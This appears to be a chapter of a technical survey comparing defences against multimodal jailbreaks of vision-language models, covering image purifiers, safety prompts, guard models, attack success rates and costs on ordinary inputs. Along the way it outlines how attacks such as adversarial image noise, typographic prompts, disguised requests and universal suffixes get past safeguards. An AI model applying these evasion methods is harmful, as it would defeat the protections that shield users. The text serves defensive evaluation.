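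CIDER checks how the match between image and text changes when a diffusion model denoises the image. The match should change more for an image optimised to support a harmful request than for an ordinary photograph. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the diffusion model produces eight denoised images and the detector uses the lowest similarity score. This took 8.5 seconds per request.

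Yeon and colleagues propose a faster detector, FlowGuard, which took 1.3 seconds. It runs the VLM three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with the full request. Each run gives a probability distribution for the first token of the answer, written $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$. One of FlowGuard's four measures is

$$S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{mm})$$

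where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the token. With an ordinary photograph and question, the model is usually more certain when it has both, so $S$ is positive. An attack can make it less certain. The other measures compare the three distributions with each other. An anomaly detector trained on 10,000 ordinary pairs of images and questions then flags unusual combinations.

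This design suits requests that are harmful only when the image and text are combined, such as a photo of household chemicals with a question about what to cook with them. It requires token probabilities, which many models accessed through an API provide only in part. On GPT-4.1-mini, Yeon and colleagues used the 20 most probable tokens, and attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on average.

Many combined defences use a safety instruction for the text half. The instruction adds words to the prompt and relies on the model to act on them, so it is not strictly a filter, which would check, change or reject the user's words. It is therefore weak when the model cannot recognise the harm, but it can help against image attacks because the model receives the instruction whether the attack comes through the image or the text.

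The operator also has to choose whether to train the purifier and filter separately or jointly. If they are trained separately, either is easy to replace when a better one appears. Joint training can teach one to handle what the other misses, but replacing either may then require retraining.

### How BlueSuffix works

BlueSuffix has three parts, and only the last needs training. First, DiffPure cleans the image.

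Next, GPT-4o uses a template to check the prompt for hidden security or ethical risks. If it finds none, it returns the prompt unchanged. Otherwise it analyses the risk and rewrites the prompt so that another model will more easily recognise the problem and refuse. Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewriting the prompt without altering its meaning. In practice it is also a harm check by a model much stronger than the open models that BlueSuffix protects in their tests.

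Finally, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, generates a short suffix containing a safety reminder for the VLM, or a hint about how to answer if the question is ordinary. BlueSuffix appends this suffix to the rewritten prompt and sends it to the VLM with the cleaned image.

Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator by reinforcement learning. For each rewritten prompt $\hat{x}_t$, the generator $\pi$ writes a suffix $s$, the VLM gives an answer $y$, and GPT-4o awards a reward $R(y)$ of 1 for a harmless answer or 0 for a harmful one. Training maximises

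$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_t)}\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_t)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_t)\big)$$

The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the generator for moving too far from the original GPT-2, $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, which helps stop it from producing the same phrase every time. Training took about 300 epochs and used only answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same generator then protected the other models.

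The suffix generator receives only the text, although Zhao and colleagues say that the suffix uses information from both channels. The image influences the generator only during training, through the reward, so two people who send the same prompt with different pictures will get suffixes drawn from the same distribution.

Their evidence for the claim is a measurement of mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. On 50 requests, the mutual information between input and answer rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they counted the suffix as part of the input. But for any input $X$, added text $S$ and answer $Y$,

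$$I(X, S; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(S; Y \mid X) \geq I(X; Y)$$

Adding any text to the input can therefore never lower the true value. A small rise does not show that the suffix uses the image.

### Which attacks each layer covers

Zhao and colleagues tested the layers separately and together. The VAA and ImgJP attacks optimise the image, GCG and AutoDAN alter the text, and BAP combines a universal image perturbation with a rewritten request. The safety prompt comes from an earlier method that optimises its wording to move the model's internal state towards refusal. The table shows attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge.

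| Attack | Channel | No defence | DiffPure | Safety prompt | DiffPure and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | Image | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| ImgJP | Image | 75.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| GCG | Text | 60.0% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 80.0% | 80.0% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| BAP | Both | 61.0% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 11.8% | 4.7% |

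DiffPure makes almost no difference against GCG's universal suffixes, and adding it to the safety prompt leaves the success rate at 21%. DiffPure also had little or no effect on the other models, lowering GCG's success rate from 46% to 44% on MiniGPT-4 and leaving it at 58% on InstructBLIP and 7% on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The safety prompt covers a wider range of attacks. ImgJP attacks through the image, but the safety prompt reduced its success more than DiffPure did because the harmful request is still in the text, where the model can recognise it. The prompt did much less against VAA, whose success rate fell from 57.5% to 50%, a difference of three requests out of 40.

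Even without BlueSuffix, combining DiffPure with the safety prompt compares reasonably well with retraining. The same five attacks succeeded 10% to 71% of the time against VLGuard, which fine-tunes the model on safety examples, and 5% to 42% of the time against a method based on adversarial training. Each method did better than the combination on some attacks and worse on others, so an operator who cannot change the model's weights is not necessarily worse off.

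BlueSuffix's zeros come from small samples. If an attack fails on all $n$ requests, the highest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is about 3% for the 100 requests used with ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN, and about 7% for the 40 used with VAA. The advantage over the simpler combination is still clear in every row.

A more serious weakness is that Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts, reward the suffix generator and judge the final answers. The generator may have learned to elicit answers that GPT-4o in particular rates as harmless. They also scored toxicity with a separate classifier, Perspective API. The average score under the BAP attack fell from 0.20 to 0.03 with BlueSuffix, but they consider the classifier too lenient to identify jailbreaks.

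The tests also don't cover attacks that write the harmful request as words in the image, or attacks that use a suffix optimised to work with any picture, as GhostPrompt does.

### When both layers miss the same requests

It is tempting to estimate the strength of a combined defence by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. Let $p_0$ be the success rate with no defence, $p_I$ the rate with only the image defence and $p_T$ the rate with only the text defence. The image defence lets through a share $p_I/p_0$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the text defence lets through $p_T/p_0$. If the two fail independently, the rate with both is

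$$p_{\text{both}} = p_0 \cdot \frac{p_I}{p_0} \cdot \frac{p_T}{p_0} = \frac{p_I\, p_T}{p_0}$$

For BAP on LLaVA, the formula gives $32.47 \times 28.36 / 61.02 \approx 15.1\%$. Zhao and colleagues do not make this calculation. The predictions below come from applying it to their results for DiffPure and the safety prompt.

| Attack | LLaVA: predicted / measured | MiniGPT-4: predicted / measured | InstructBLIP: predicted / measured |
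|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.7% / 21.0% | 15.3% / 15.0% | 22.0% / 21.0% |
| ImgJP | 20.4% / 19.0% | 14.9% / 16.0% | 19.2% / 17.0% |
| BAP | 15.1% / 11.8% | 7.9% / 16.1% | 9.8% / 19.3% |

The close match for GCG is only weak evidence that the two defences work independently, because DiffPure lets nearly every GCG attack through and the prediction is therefore essentially the rate for the safety prompt alone. ImgJP is a better test because both defences reduce its success. Its predictions are within about 2 percentage points of the measured rates, a difference that chance alone could easily produce with 100 requests.

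Against BAP, however, the combined defence let through about twice as many attacks on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP as would be expected if the two defences failed independently. The BAP test used 1,680 questions, so chance should account for only about one percentage point of the difference.

One explanation is that some requests get past both layers. Suppose that 15% of the requests succeed on MiniGPT-4 whatever the defences do, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. The expected rate is then

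$$15 + \frac{(22.83 - 15)(21.42 - 15)}{62.26 - 15} \approx 16.1\%$$

This equals the measured rate. For InstructBLIP, the share would have to be about 19% for the same calculation to match. The match does not prove the explanation, because the share could be adjusted to fit. However, requests that the models answer even without an attack would behave this way. MiniGPT-4 answered 29% of the plain requests in RedTeam-2K, another collection of harmful questions, and InstructBLIP answered 30%.

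LLaVA answered 34% of those plain requests, yet its combined defence did better than predicted. Each layer may have made the other more effective on LLaVA. For example, removing the image noise may make the model more responsive to the safety prompt. BAP optimises its image and text to work together, so weakening one could also weaken the other. Zhao and colleagues did not run a test that would distinguish these possibilities.

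On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the second layer brought no benefit against BAP or VAA. With images made on three open models, BAP succeeded between 1.4% and 2.7% of the time with DiffPure, between 1.8% and 2.2% with the safety prompt, and between 2.1% and 2.9% with both. If the two defences worked independently, the combined rate would be below 0.2%. DiffPure alone stopped every VAA attack, but 9 of 120 attempts succeeded when the safety prompt was added. Against ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN, the combination beat the better single layer by only 1 or 2 percentage points. These numbers are small enough for quirks of the judge to matter. Still, an operator should test the complete defence on the model it will protect, because the independence formula can be badly wrong in either direction.

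### What each part of BlueSuffix contributes

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of BlueSuffix and repeated the BAP test on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Gemini. The prompt rewriter and the suffix generator were each quite effective alone, about equally so, and did much better together. Rewriting worked better with the suffix than with DiffPure, the image purifier, so the suffix contributed more.

DiffPure alone roughly halved BAP's success on LLaVA. The ablation suggests that the rewriter and the suffix already stop many of the attacks that DiffPure would have stopped. That overlap is specific to BAP, where the text contains a harmful request, so it is no reason to drop DiffPure when an altered image comes with an innocent question.

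In some cases, using the rewriter without the suffix made the attack stronger than leaving the prompt alone, even when DiffPure cleaned the image. GPT-4o tends to make prompts more detailed. If it keeps the harmful request and adds detail without making the danger clear, the VLM may receive a more effective jailbreak than the attacker wrote. An operator who uses a rewriter should run a harm classifier on both the original and rewritten prompts.

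The ablation does not cover GCG, so it is unclear which part cut the success rate of universal suffixes from 21% under the simpler combination to zero. Rewriting is a good candidate, since paraphrasing removed almost all of GCG's effect on Vicuna in the 2023 tests, and MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use versions of Vicuna as their language model. However, in an example from Zhao and colleagues, the rewritten prompt repeats the jailbreak and then adds a warning that it may be malicious. A rewriter that copies the prompt this way could also copy the adversarial suffix, and the defence would then depend on the warning or the learned suffix. An operator should check whether rewriting alone stops GCG before training a suffix generator for that purpose.

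Operators who do not want to send users' prompts to another company can use the small open model Llama-3-8B as the rewriter instead of GPT-4o. With Llama-3-8B, BAP's average success rate was 5.0% on LLaVA and 6.2% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 4.7% and 9.4% with GPT-4o.

The BAP results in the coverage table may overstate how well BlueSuffix works, because Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator on BAP attacks covering the same 13 topics. The RedTeam-2K questions are a fairer test because they were not used in training. The table compares the BAP attack with plain requests paired with a clean image.

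| Model | Plain request, no defence | Plain request, BlueSuffix | BAP, no defence | BAP, BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.80% | 8.00% | 80.20% | 7.05% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.15% | 16.95% | 82.20% | 14.90% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.05% | 10.10% | 77.05% | 9.60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, with images made on LLaVA | 3.25% | 2.40% | 52.95% | 2.50% |

BlueSuffix removes nearly all of BAP's advantage over asking a harmful question directly. The attempts that still succeed do so mostly because the model answers some harmful questions even without an attack. Better purification is unlikely to reduce these successes much, but a stricter content classifier or a model with better safety training could.

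### Noise and text optimised for defence

*UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapts an attacker's method for defence. It searches for noise that makes a harmful answer less likely, much as an attacker searches for noise that makes one more likely. It then adds this noise without removing the attacker's pattern.

The search starts with LLaVA-1.5, one adversarial image $v_{\text{adv}}$ and 574 harmful strings $c_i$ from AdvBench. With $x_{\text{sys}}$ as the model's system prompt, it looks for the noise

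$$v_{\text{sg}} = \arg\min_{\lVert v \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \sum_{i} \log p\big(c_i \mid x_{\text{sys}},\, v_{\text{adv}} + v\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change to any colour value. The adversarial image comes from an attack with no such limit, because Oh and colleagues wanted the noise to withstand the worst case.

They then optimise a safety text with this noise in place. The search begins with random tokens and replaces them one at a time, using gradients to find replacements that make the harmful strings less probable. The result is usually 16 tokens long and often ungrammatical, like a GCG suffix. A simpler version uses the fixed sentence "DO NOT include harmful content in your response".

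Once the search is finished, the operator adds the same noise to every image and the same text to every prompt. Adding them takes almost no computation and no access to the protected model, although the search requires the weights of an open model.

Oh and colleagues paired adversarial images with RealToxicityPrompts and counted an attack as successful if Perspective API scored the answer above 0.5 for toxicity, threats, profanity, sexual content or attacks on identity. These are the results on LLaVA-1.5:

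| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Optimised noise, up to 32 steps | 53.7% |
| Optimised noise, up to 64 steps | 38.8% |
| Optimised text, 16 tokens | 56.2% |
| Fixed sentence | 67.4% |
| Optimised noise and optimised text | 25.2% |
| Optimised noise and fixed sentence | 25.7% |
| Blur | 39.0% |
| Image compression | 37.7% |
| DiffPure | 40.4% |

The combined versions clearly beat either defence alone. How much the two defences help each other depends on the noise limit, which Oh and colleagues do not list beside the combined results. Elsewhere they recommend a limit of 32 steps, because 64 can reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. If the defences failed independently, the combination with optimised text would let through 37.0% of attacks at 32 steps and 26.7% at 64. The measured rate was 25.2%, which could mean that joint training helped a great deal, if the limit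 was 32, or hardly at all, if it was 64.

The value of the optimised noise is also uncertain. At 64 steps it did about as well as blur or compression, which need no search, and at 32 steps it did considerably worse. If the two defences worked independently, compression combined with the optimised text would give 26.0%, close to UniGuard's result. Oh and colleagues did not test that combination, so their results do not show that an operator needs the noise.

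The fixed sentence looks like the safer choice for the text defence. On LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, it did nearly as well as UniGuard's optimised text when combined with noise. On InstructBLIP, attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time without a defence, 59.4% with the optimised text and 43.8% with the fixed sentence. The optimised text was found using LLaVA, so it may rely on features that InstructBLIP lacks, whereas any model that follows instructions can use an ordinary sentence.

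Blur and DiffPure raised the attack success rate on InstructBLIP, to 69.3% and 68.3%. This is another reason to test an image defence on the model it will protect. On GPT-4o, the provider's own filter blocked about 30% of the adversarial prompts and only about 10% of the rest succeeded, so UniGuard had little room to lower the rate further.

*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the same results but does not independently confirm them. It compares UniGuard with its own defence and gives attack success rates on LLaVA of 81.61% without a defence and 25.17% with UniGuard. Both match the original figures to the second decimal, as do all five scores for separate kinds of harm. The UniGuard figures for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also match. A new run would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers, so Darabi and colleagues probably copied the original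 figures.

They also tested Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that Oh and colleagues did not test. UniGuard cut the success rate from 30.4% to 19.9%, CIDER to 21.7%, and EigenShield to 17.3%. Blur, compression and DiffPure each raised it to about 35% or 36%. EigenShield filters the vectors that represent the image inside the model, so an operator who rents a model could not use it.

### Results on newer models and attacks

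*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) tested UniGuard, JailGuard and CIDER on GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, against four newer attacks. CS-DJ distracts the model with a collage of images, and FigStep writes the request in the image. MML disguises the request so that the model has to decode it from the image and text, and HIMRD splits the harmful intent between image and text. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful, addressed the request and gave a reasonable amount of detail.

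| Attack | No defence | UniGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | 23.0% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| FigStep | 9.7% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| MML | 56.6% | 49.5% | 56.1% | 55.5% | 37.9% |
| HIMRD | 12.9% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% |

All three worked well against CS-DJ, but the two detectors barely affected the other attacks. AdaShield-S, which only adds a defensive prompt, beat UniGuard on three of the four attacks. A defence that handles both images and text is therefore not automatically better than one that handles only text.

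MML got past most defences, probably because altering pixels or adding a general safety warning does not help a model that fails to recognise a disguised request. But the guard model QGuard, which examines the request, cut MML's success rate to 0.1%, and another guard model, MLLM-Protector, which examines the answer, cut it to 0.3%. CS-DJ still succeeded 18.7% of the time against QGuard, so pairing QGuard with UniGuard could cover all four attacks. Jia and colleagues did not test such pairs, and these success rates do not show how many ordinary requests QGuard would refuse. MML is also less effective against some newer models. Without any added defence, it succeeded 15.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 7.5% on Claude Sonnet 4, but 50.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

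Yeon and colleagues published a further comparison in July 2026, but they tested UniGuard's fixed sentence without its image noise, so their results apply only to the text half. The table shows success rates on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. ArtPrompt disguises sensitive words as character art in the prompt, VAJM adds noise to the image, and CBSC uses colours in the image to encode words that the prompt leaves out. Llama Guard 4 is a trained classifier that checks the image and text together.

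| Attack | No defence | UniGuard's sentence | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 39.5% | 15.2% | 33.1% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| ArtPrompt | 53.5% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| VAJM | 52.1% | 45.1% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 6.4% |
| CBSC | 96.1% | 81.5% | 24.8% | 21.2% | 9.4% |

The safety sentence more than halved compliance with plain requests but was much weaker once the attacker disguised the request or altered the image. CIDER did little against plain requests and ArtPrompt, where denoising the image reveals nothing, but much more against attacks that involve the image. Judging by these figures, a safety sentence and an image detector would complement each other, but Yeon and colleagues tested them only separately. FlowGuard and Llama Guard 4, which both take the image and text together, had the most even coverage.

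The two comparisons give different results for typographic images. On LLaVA-1.5, Yeon and colleagues found that FigStep's success rate fell from 84.0% to 15.6% with CIDER, 4.1% with Llama Guard 4 and 9.8% with the caption-based defence ECSO. On GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues found that FigStep's success rate was 9.7% without a defence, 9.2% with CIDER, 9.4% with Llama Guard 4 and 8.3% with ECSO.

Different settings may explain some of this, particularly for CIDER, whose results depend on the threshold. GPT-4o's existing refusal of most FigStep requests is another likely cause. If the added defences mainly catch requests that GPT-4o would refuse anyway, they will look very effective on LLaVA and nearly useless on GPT-4o. In that case, the model's own safety training acts as another layer of defence, and it fails on some of the same requests as the added defences. An operator of a well-trained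 commercial model should therefore choose an extra defence based on how many attacks it stops that the model alone does not.

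## Measuring the loss on ordinary inputs

Most people who use a deployed model are not attacking it, and a defence can make the service worse for them in four ways. The model may answer wrongly because cleaning damaged the image, or answer a different question because a rewriter changed the prompt. The defence may refuse a harmless request. It also adds time and computation. An operator should measure each effect separately, because a single quality score does not show which component to fix.

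| Cost | Inputs to test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged image | Clean images with questions that depend on them, including small print | Accuracy with and without the image cleaner |
| Changed meaning | Harmless prompts, including some that sound dangerous | Whether the answer to the rewritten prompt still satisfies the original |
| Refusals | A large sample of ordinary traffic | Share of requests that the defence rejects or the model newly refuses |
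| Time and computation | Ordinary requests at normal load | Added seconds for typical and slow requests, memory, extra model calls |

For the first two costs, the operator should run the same inputs with and without the defence. If $a_i$ is 1 when the undefended model answers input $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the same for the defended model, the loss over $n$ inputs is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)$$

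Lin and colleagues call this the clean cost.

### Two results for the same purifier

The published figures for DiffPure seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues, who built BlueSuffix, found that DiffPure lowered the share of good answers to ordinary requests from 81.6% to 78.8%. Oh and colleagues, who built UniGuard, found that it lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 41.2%. Both groups worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5.

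However, one test depended on the image much more than the other. Zhao and colleagues attached a harmless image to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions for text-only models, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer addressed the prompt. A model can answer such prompts well without using the image, so DiffPure could have ruined the image with little effect on the score. Oh and colleagues used 1,000 questions from A-OKVQA, which are each about a photograph and also require general knowledge.

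| Defence | Good answers to text-only prompts | Accuracy on questions about a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| DiffPure | 78.8% | 41.2% |
| Safety prompt | 74.8% | – |
| DiffPure and safety prompt | 74.0% | – |
| BlueSuffix | 78.0% | – |
| Blur | – | 80.1% |
| Image compression | – | 78.1% |
| SmoothLLM | – | 79.5% |
| UniGuard, optimised text | – | 81.8% |
| UniGuard, fixed sentence | – | 77.2% |

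The kind of question may not explain the whole gap, because the settings may differ too. Neither paper states how much noise DiffPure added. Zhao and colleagues also describe the purifier once as the original DiffPure model and once as a denoiser fine-tuned on pairs of clean and attacked images.

Oh and colleagues may have run DiffPure at a harsh setting. In tests by Fu and colleagues, DiffPure lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 37.1% to 20.9%. This is a 44% relative loss, compared with 50% on A-OKVQA. Purification should hurt reading text much more than answering general questions about a scene, so the similar losses suggest that the A-OKVQA test used stronger noise or a lower resolution. At the setting used in the UniGuard study, DiffPure was a poor choice because blur and compression stopped about as many attacks and lowered accuracy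 by only 1.9 and 3.9 points, respectively.

The small loss in the first test, 14 fewer good answers out of 500, is also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues do not report how many answers got worse and how many improved. If 14 got worse and none improved, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 1.4 to 4.2 points. If 44 got worse and 30 improved, the interval is −0.6 to 6.2 points, so the loss could be due to chance. An operator who keeps the result for every input can distinguish these cases.

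The 2.8-point loss is therefore very weak evidence about damage to images. The 40.8-point loss shows that a purifier can do severe damage, but not how large the loss would be with a well-chosen setting.

### Noise level and resolution

To measure the effect of the noise level in their web-shop test, Lin and colleagues purified the pages at full resolution with different amounts of noise, on a scale where 0 adds none and 1 leaves almost pure noise. The last column gives the agent's accuracy when an attacker who did not know the defence changed one photo by up to 64 steps.

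| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

Each increase in noise lowered performance on clean pages further. Increases beyond 0.3 no longer improved protection, presumably because the purifier was damaging the photos the agent needed. The attacked set contains only 60 pages, so the small differences among the last three rows could be due to chance.

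A small loss on ordinary inputs may mean that a defence does very little. DiffCAP, which chooses the noise level for each picture, lost only 1.0 point on clean shop pages and nothing measurable on TextVQA. But on attacked pages the agent was right only 30% of the time, compared with at most 28% without a defence. Lin and colleagues therefore compare defences at settings with similar losses on clean inputs, which is fairer than comparing each at its default setting.

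Resolution can matter even more than noise. Shrinking photographs to 256 by 256 pixels lowered TextVQA scores by 35.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 58.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At full resolution, Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 4.0 points, but this required purifying each photograph 20 times, having the model answer 20 times, and taking a vote. With a single purification, it lost about 10.8 points.

Purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, because the damage falls on the part that the task depends on. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photo of the requested product, accuracy fell to 21%, about what guessing among five products would give. Blanking out another product's photo left it at 93.5%.

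Blanking the whole image is also a useful check on a test set. If accuracy barely changes, the questions cannot measure image damage. The AlpacaEval prompts would probably fail this check.

### Small print and tiny objects

Reading text in images should be tested separately because an average over many tasks can hide errors in it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, tested DiffPure on MM-Vet, a benchmark of skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic. The loss was largest for reading text. In one example, a user asks for the total price of two wines on a list, which cost $139.99 and $109.99. The correct total is $249.98, but after purification the model answered $233.98. A user would have no reason to doubt that answer without checking the list.

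Fu and colleagues found that DiffPure did worse on TextVQA than JPEG-DL, the trainable form of compression, and attribute this to the loss of fine detail. Zhang, Xie and colleagues add that DiffPure often distorts images unlike those its diffusion model was trained on, such as faces when the training images were natural scenes. Invoices and charts differ even more from natural scenes. An operator who handles such documents should test the purifier on the same kinds, with questions whose answers are a single digit, date or axis label.

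Oh and colleagues report that UniGuard's added noise has little effect on MM-Vet scores when it changes each colour value by at most 16 or 32 steps, but risks lowering accuracy at 64. Recognition and language generation declined most.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose Gradient Token Masking, a defence that changes the model's image vectors rather than the pixels. It measures how strongly each vector affects the model's internal state just before the first word of the answer, then replaces the most influential 5% with zeros. They were concerned that this might erase a small object that a user was asking about, so they tested it on HR-Bench-4K, a set of questions about tiny details in very large images. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Its MM-Vet score fell by a similar amount, from 62.3 to 56.8, so the loss was not unusually large for small objects. Still, a loss of 5.5 points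 on MM-Vet is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method causes virtually no degradation. Masking also requires gradients, so it does not suit a model rented through an API that doesn't provide them.

### Rewritten prompts and added instructions

The AlpacaEval test is more informative about the text half of a defence. BlueSuffix produced 390 good answers, only four fewer than DiffPure alone, so its rewriter and suffix did little harm. The safety prompt alone reduced good answers from 408 to 374. Zhao and colleagues say that training BlueSuffix's suffix generator without the two purifiers tends to harm ordinary answers more, though they give no figure.

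BlueSuffix's small loss is unsurprising, because GPT-4o rewrites only prompts it classifies as risky and probably left most AlpacaEval prompts unchanged. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, are a harder test. If the rewriter makes a mistake on one, the main model can refuse to answer, and a test set needs enough of these prompts to measure how often that happens.

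Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare the meaning of prompts before and after BlueSuffix changed them. The average score was 4.82 out of 5 with GPT-4o as the rewriter and 4.87 with Llama-3-8B. These scores are weak evidence about ordinary use because all the prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of unsafe requests. The scale is also lenient, since a rewrite can get full marks if its main idea is similar, even if it changes a date or drops a condition. It would be better to generate answers to both versions and have a judge that can see the image score them against the original question.

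Adding a sentence to the user's prompt can also change the answer. Both versions of UniGuard add noise to the image, so the difference in text probably explains why the fixed sentence scored 4.6 points lower than the optimised string on A-OKVQA. A warning about harm may make the model more cautious or change the form of its answers, but Oh and colleagues do not analyse the errors. The fixed sentence worked better against attacks on InstructBLIP, so an operator has to weigh that benefit against a possible loss of accuracy.

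### The cost of retraining

Retraining can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 to resist GhostPrompt, their universal suffix that works across images, by training it to give correct answers on 100 clean images paired with adversarial prompts. Over five passes through the data, GhostPrompt's success rate fell from about 60% to 20%, but accuracy on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, fell from about 92% to 65%.

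The accuracy loss affects every user, including those who never encounter an attack. A perplexity filter, by contrast, wrongly rejects some ordinary requests but does not change the answers to the rest.

Retraining may not always be this damaging. A hundred examples is a very small training set, and mixing in ordinary questions might have preserved more of the model's skills, as the training for DiffPure-VLM aimed to do. The starting accuracy of 92% is also unusually high for a 2023 model on VQAv2, so the sample of questions may have been easy.

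### How false positives add up

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag ordinary requests. Suppose 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks, and a filter detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. It catches 90 attacks and raises $99{,}900 \times 0.01 = 999$ false alarms. The share of flagged inputs that are attacks is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8.3\%$$

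The perplexity filters tested in 2023 had average false positive rates of 6.3% and 8.9%, so they would wrongly flag about 6,300 or 8,900 of every 100,000 harmless inputs.

A two-part defence often rejects a request if either filter flags it. If each filter has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^2 = 1.99\%$$

That is about 1,988 false alarms in the same traffic. The total will be lower if both filters tend to flag the same unusual inputs, but it cannot fall below the number of false alarms from the worse filter alone.

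Rejecting a request only when both filters flag it would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but it would also let many attacks through, because an attack that uses only pixel noise or only a text suffix might trigger just one filter. It would be better to send anything that either filter flags to a slower, more accurate check. In the one-filter example, if that check confirmed 90% of the real attacks and cleared 90% of the false alarms, the system would catch 81 attacks and refuse about 100 ordinary requests. Only 1,089 of the 100,000 inputs would need the second check.

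Measuring low false positive rates takes a large sample. If a filter flags none of 218 ordinary questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 ordinary inputs with no flags. The sample should resemble the operator's own traffic, including code, foreign languages and medical questions if users send them.

The operator should also count the model's own refusals, since an added instruction or image can make the model refuse a request that no filter rejected. For example, attaching a decoy image to every request raised one model's refusal rate on harmless requests to as much as 79%.

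### Attacks that cause false positives

An attacker can also cause false positives. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied guard models, which screen images and text before they reach the main model. In their scenario, an attacker adds faint noise to harmless pictures and posts them online. When people download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, the guard model rejects those requests as unsafe.

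The researchers tested four open guard models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, with everyday pictures and realistic questions that they had not used to make the noise. The guards rejected 70% to 81% of the requests when each colour value changed by up to 8 steps, and 76% to 86% when it changed by up to 16. The attacker could also choose the reason for the rejection. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, about 80% of the altered pictures led the guard to report violent crime, which could seriously harm a user whose service suspends accounts automatically.

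Simple image cleaning helped only a little. Against the 8-step attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision, JPEG compression reduced the rejection rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, Gaussian blur to 67.0%, and averaging neighbouring pixels to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues did not test a diffusion purifier.

The attack's main limitation is that it requires the guard model's weights. Pictures made for one guard caused fewer than 4% of requests to fail on another. An operator who uses an unmodified open guard is therefore much more exposed than one whose guard is private. A second guard with a different image encoder could also help by reviewing rejections, though it would need to be good enough not to release real attacks.

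On clean pictures, the guards rejected at most 0.4% of requests. That figure is not a realistic false positive rate, because the researchers had kept only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe and had replaced any question that triggered a rejection when paired with the clean picture.

A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic can therefore rise sharply once an attacker interferes. If 1,000 of the 99,900 ordinary requests in the earlier example contained such a picture and the guard rejected 80% of those requests, it would refuse about 800 more ordinary requests.

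### Time and memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues timed several defences on the same hardware, a machine with RTX 4090 graphics processors.

| Defence | Seconds per request | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 15.66 GiB |
| Gradient Token Masking | 3.50 | 16.96 GiB |
| DiffPure | 7.22 | 18.33 GiB |
| CIDER | 8.78 | 18.49 GiB |
| ECSO | 8.87 | 15.66 GiB |
| JailGuard | 25.35 | 15.67 GiB |

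DiffPure and CIDER need more memory because they load a diffusion model. ECSO and JailGuard need almost no extra memory, but they run the main model several times. This makes users wait longer and costs more for an operator who pays for each call to a rented model.

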